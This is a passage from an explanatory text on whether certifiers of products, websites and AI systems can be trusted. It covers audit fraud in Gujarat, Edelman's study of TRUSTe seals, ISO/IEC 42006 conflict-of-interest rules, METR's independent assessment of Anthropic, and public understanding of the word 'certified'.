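The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, a plant could bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody rechecked the readings.

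Certifying AI differs from measuring smoke in Gujarat, where the regulator could cut off a plant's electricity, which gave plants a strong reason to want false reports. A certifier with an international name may also have more to lose than a small audit firm. But the X-ray company, too, chooses and pays its certifier. Its model would be easier to recheck than a chimney, because an exact copy of version 3.2 does not change from week to week. If a second laboratory repeated a random 20 per cent of tests, a laboratory that invented ten results would have an 89 per cent chance of having at least one rechecked (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89).

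### Websites with a trust seal

A certifier can also mislead buyers without falsifying anything, simply by asking too little of applicants. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, studied TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer of privacy seals for websites. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board Edelman sat. SiteAdvisor's computers entered a different email address in each web form to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the programs that sites offered to check them for spyware. Among about half a million popular sites, the results were:

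| | Sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4 per cent |
| Without one | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5 per cent |

A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's sample, 17 of every 10,000 trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 38 of every 10,000 untrustworthy ones. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for the sites' popularity and type.

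Selection explains this result, but here dubious sites were more likely to seek the seal, whereas in the workplace-safety studies the employers that sought certification already had fewer injuries. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own accounts of their practices, and some of its rules repeated what the law or credit card companies already required, so a dubious site could get the seal easily. Such a site also had more to gain from the seal than one that visitors already trusted. Makers of poor X-ray software would have the same motive to seek certification.

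TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding, which Edelman had circulated before publication. It replied that 12 per cent of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Those figures show that applicants had to do some work, but not that TRUSTe turned away the right ones. A better defence is that SiteAdvisor tested for things TRUSTe had never promised. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and still meet TRUSTe's rules. So the seal may have been accurate about TRUSTe's narrow criteria, while visitors took it as a sign of good business practices in general.

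A competitor, BBBOnLine, evaluated applicants in more detail. Only three of its 287 certified sites in the sample, about 1 per cent, were untrustworthy, though such a small number could be due to chance. It had issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applications, and later closed the programme to new applicants. This fits poorly with the market argument that buyers will reward the more credible seal. Edelman suggests that weak seals can survive because some users are naive and others are slow to learn how little a seal means.

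### Accreditation, liability and other safeguards

Accreditation helps guard against careless or unqualified certifiers, but it is less effective against those that want to please their clients, because accreditors do not repeat all of a certifier's work. Gujarat's regulator also approved its auditors, and many of them still reported false readings. Accreditation would protect buyers better if somebody rechecked a random sample of each certifier's results.

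Rules on conflicts of interest stop certifiers from assessing their own advice. ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (ISO/IEC 42006, 2025) forbids a certifier to advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. Nor may the certifier carry out a client's internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". An auditor may tell the X-ray company that its risk register overlooks portable machines, but may not recommend a particular solution. The certifier may teach public courses if they contain only general information.

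This ban removes the certifier's income from consultancy but not from certification. A company that dislikes a strict audit can look for another certifier when the contract ends. The mandatory calculation of audit time in ISO/IEC 42006 helps a little, much like the fixed fee in Gujarat, but the certifier still has an interest in keeping the client.

Liability could give certifiers a financial reason to be careful. ISO/IEC 42006 requires them to have insurance or an equivalent, with cover in proportion to their clients' turnover. But this insurance doesn't give an injured patient a legal claim against the certifier. TRUSTe's terms prohibited users from relying on its certifications, and the EU's highest court left the liability of PIP's certifier to national law. Edelman proposes making certifiers liable if they fail to take reasonable care.

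Even then, the deterrent depends on how often victims can prove their case. Suppose a laboratory saves €20,000 by reusing old X-rays instead of drawing a fresh sample. If this leads to a successful claim in one case out of 100, with average damages of €1 million, the expected cost is €10,000, and the laboratory still comes out €10,000 ahead. If victims won in five cases out of 100, the expected cost would be €50,000, more than the laboratory saved. Insurance weakens the deterrent further unless the insurer charges careless laboratories more.

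Outsiders can check published reports for mistakes, and a reader who knows statistics could notice that a laboratory had tested too few cases of collapsed lung. But the reports cannot include what the maker concealed from the certifier, as Arconic did with its fire tests before the Grenfell disaster. If publication is voluntary, makers with something to hide can choose a certifier that publishes little, so the scheme should require every certifier to publish. Edelman suggests publishing users' complaints as well.

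A certifier that withdraws a certificate loses a paying client and may have to explain why it issued the certificate. TRUSTe reportedly revoked only two certifications in its first ten years. From January 2003 it received 3,416 complaints, and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything. A hospital could reasonably ask a certifier how many applicants it has refused and how many certificates it has withdrawn. High numbers would not prove that the certifier is good, but a buyer should worry about a certifier that has handled thousands of complaints and never found a fault.

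### Competence and access

Honest certifiers also need skilled staff and enough access to check what they certify. The UK government wanted to build up a market for such services. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports that more than 524 companies in the UK offered some form of AI assurance in 2024 and added about £1.01 billion to the economy. The department expected this contribution to exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country overcame the barriers to adopting AI. Independent third-party firms made up a relatively small part of the market and faced many obstacles.

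An eighteenfold increase in 11 years would require many new assessors, and economic output doesn't measure their competence. The government's website now labels the roadmap as published by the Starmer government of 2024 to 2026, so buyers should check whether its plans are still policy.

For the most capable AI, more training for assessors would not be enough. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature because developers do not make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. By contrast, the laboratory that tests the X-ray model has a precise claim to check (the model misses fewer than 5 per cent of collapsed lungs) and an accepted way to test it.

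Evaluators' access has improved at one developer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic wrote that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent 11 weeks studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on models, computing power and staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate. Lorica's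 *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, and that its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate depending on the method of analysis.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what a reader can learn when the evidence is confidential. It is an assessment rather than a certification, because METR was estimating a quantity instead of checking a requirement. The report explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, while METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

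The public therefore has METR's estimate, some of the reasons for it and a table showing which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. This is much better than a report that conceals its gaps. But METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders cannot tell whether they would have chosen the same ones as METR.

METR's access also revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's report that readers of its publications could not have found. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic considered it plausible that AI had more than doubled it. METR, which had read both versions, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*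 (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. The paper's reasons are that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, as METR discloses, and that METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR's record counts against the charge that it cannot criticise Anthropic. As early as May 2026, METR (2026) wrote publicly that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic also does not pay METR, which avoids the conflict of interest that spoiled the audits in Gujarat. The point about authority is harder to answer, because METR still depends on Anthropic for access, whereas a notified body under Annex VII of the AI Act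 has a legal basis for demanding documents and data.

Anthropic could show the evidence it redacted from METR's report to a second evaluator, such as SecureBio or Accenture, both of which it also works with. If METR and the second evaluator reached their conclusions separately, the public could learn whether they agreed without seeing the evidence.

### What people understand by "certified"

Most people will never read an assessor's report. Thinks Insight & Strategy's *Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024) describes focus groups that the UK government commissioned to find out how people interpret the language of certification. The 35 participants each joined two 90-minute online discussions, a week apart. With so few participants, the results can show what kinds of misunderstanding occur but not how common they are.

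Participants found "certified" clear and reassuring. They took it to mean that an official body had checked a product against criteria and approved it, but many certifiers are private organisations. Participants understood "accreditation" less well, and many regarded "conformity assessment" as jargon. They were unsure whether a "trusted third party" was an independent body or a business, though it can be both.

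They cared more about who had issued a certificate than about how the assessment worked, and wanted the issuer to be expert and independent. Most were satisfied to know that a product was certified, without further details. But when a use seemed very risky, as with driverless cars, many would not trust the product until they had seen other people use it safely.

These answers partly support the market argument, since they suggest that people pay attention to marks. But people who do not look behind a mark cannot tell a strict scheme from a lax one, which would help a seal like TRUSTe's survive. One participant would not use a website without a padlock symbol, but the padlock only shows that the connection is encrypted, and a fraudulent shop can have one too. So someone other than the public has to check the certifiers, such as regulators or large buyers with their own experts.

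The research also suggests a problem with certificates for management systems. Participants were most comfortable with "a certified product" and least comfortable with a product from "a certified AI company", because they wrongly assumed the company would be checking itself. In ISO/IEC 42001 certification, an outside body does the auditing. The X-ray company could avoid this suspicion by shortening its statement to "certified AI", but people would then think somebody had tested the software.

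A label should therefore name the certifier and what it assessed, and state the result in ordinary words. For the X-ray model, it might read: "In an independent test, version 3.2 missed fewer than 5 in 100 collapsed lungs in adults. Not tested on children." The laboratory's name and a link to the full report would follow. People may still misunderstand this wording, so the scheme's owner should show it to a few hundred people and ask them what the laboratory tested.
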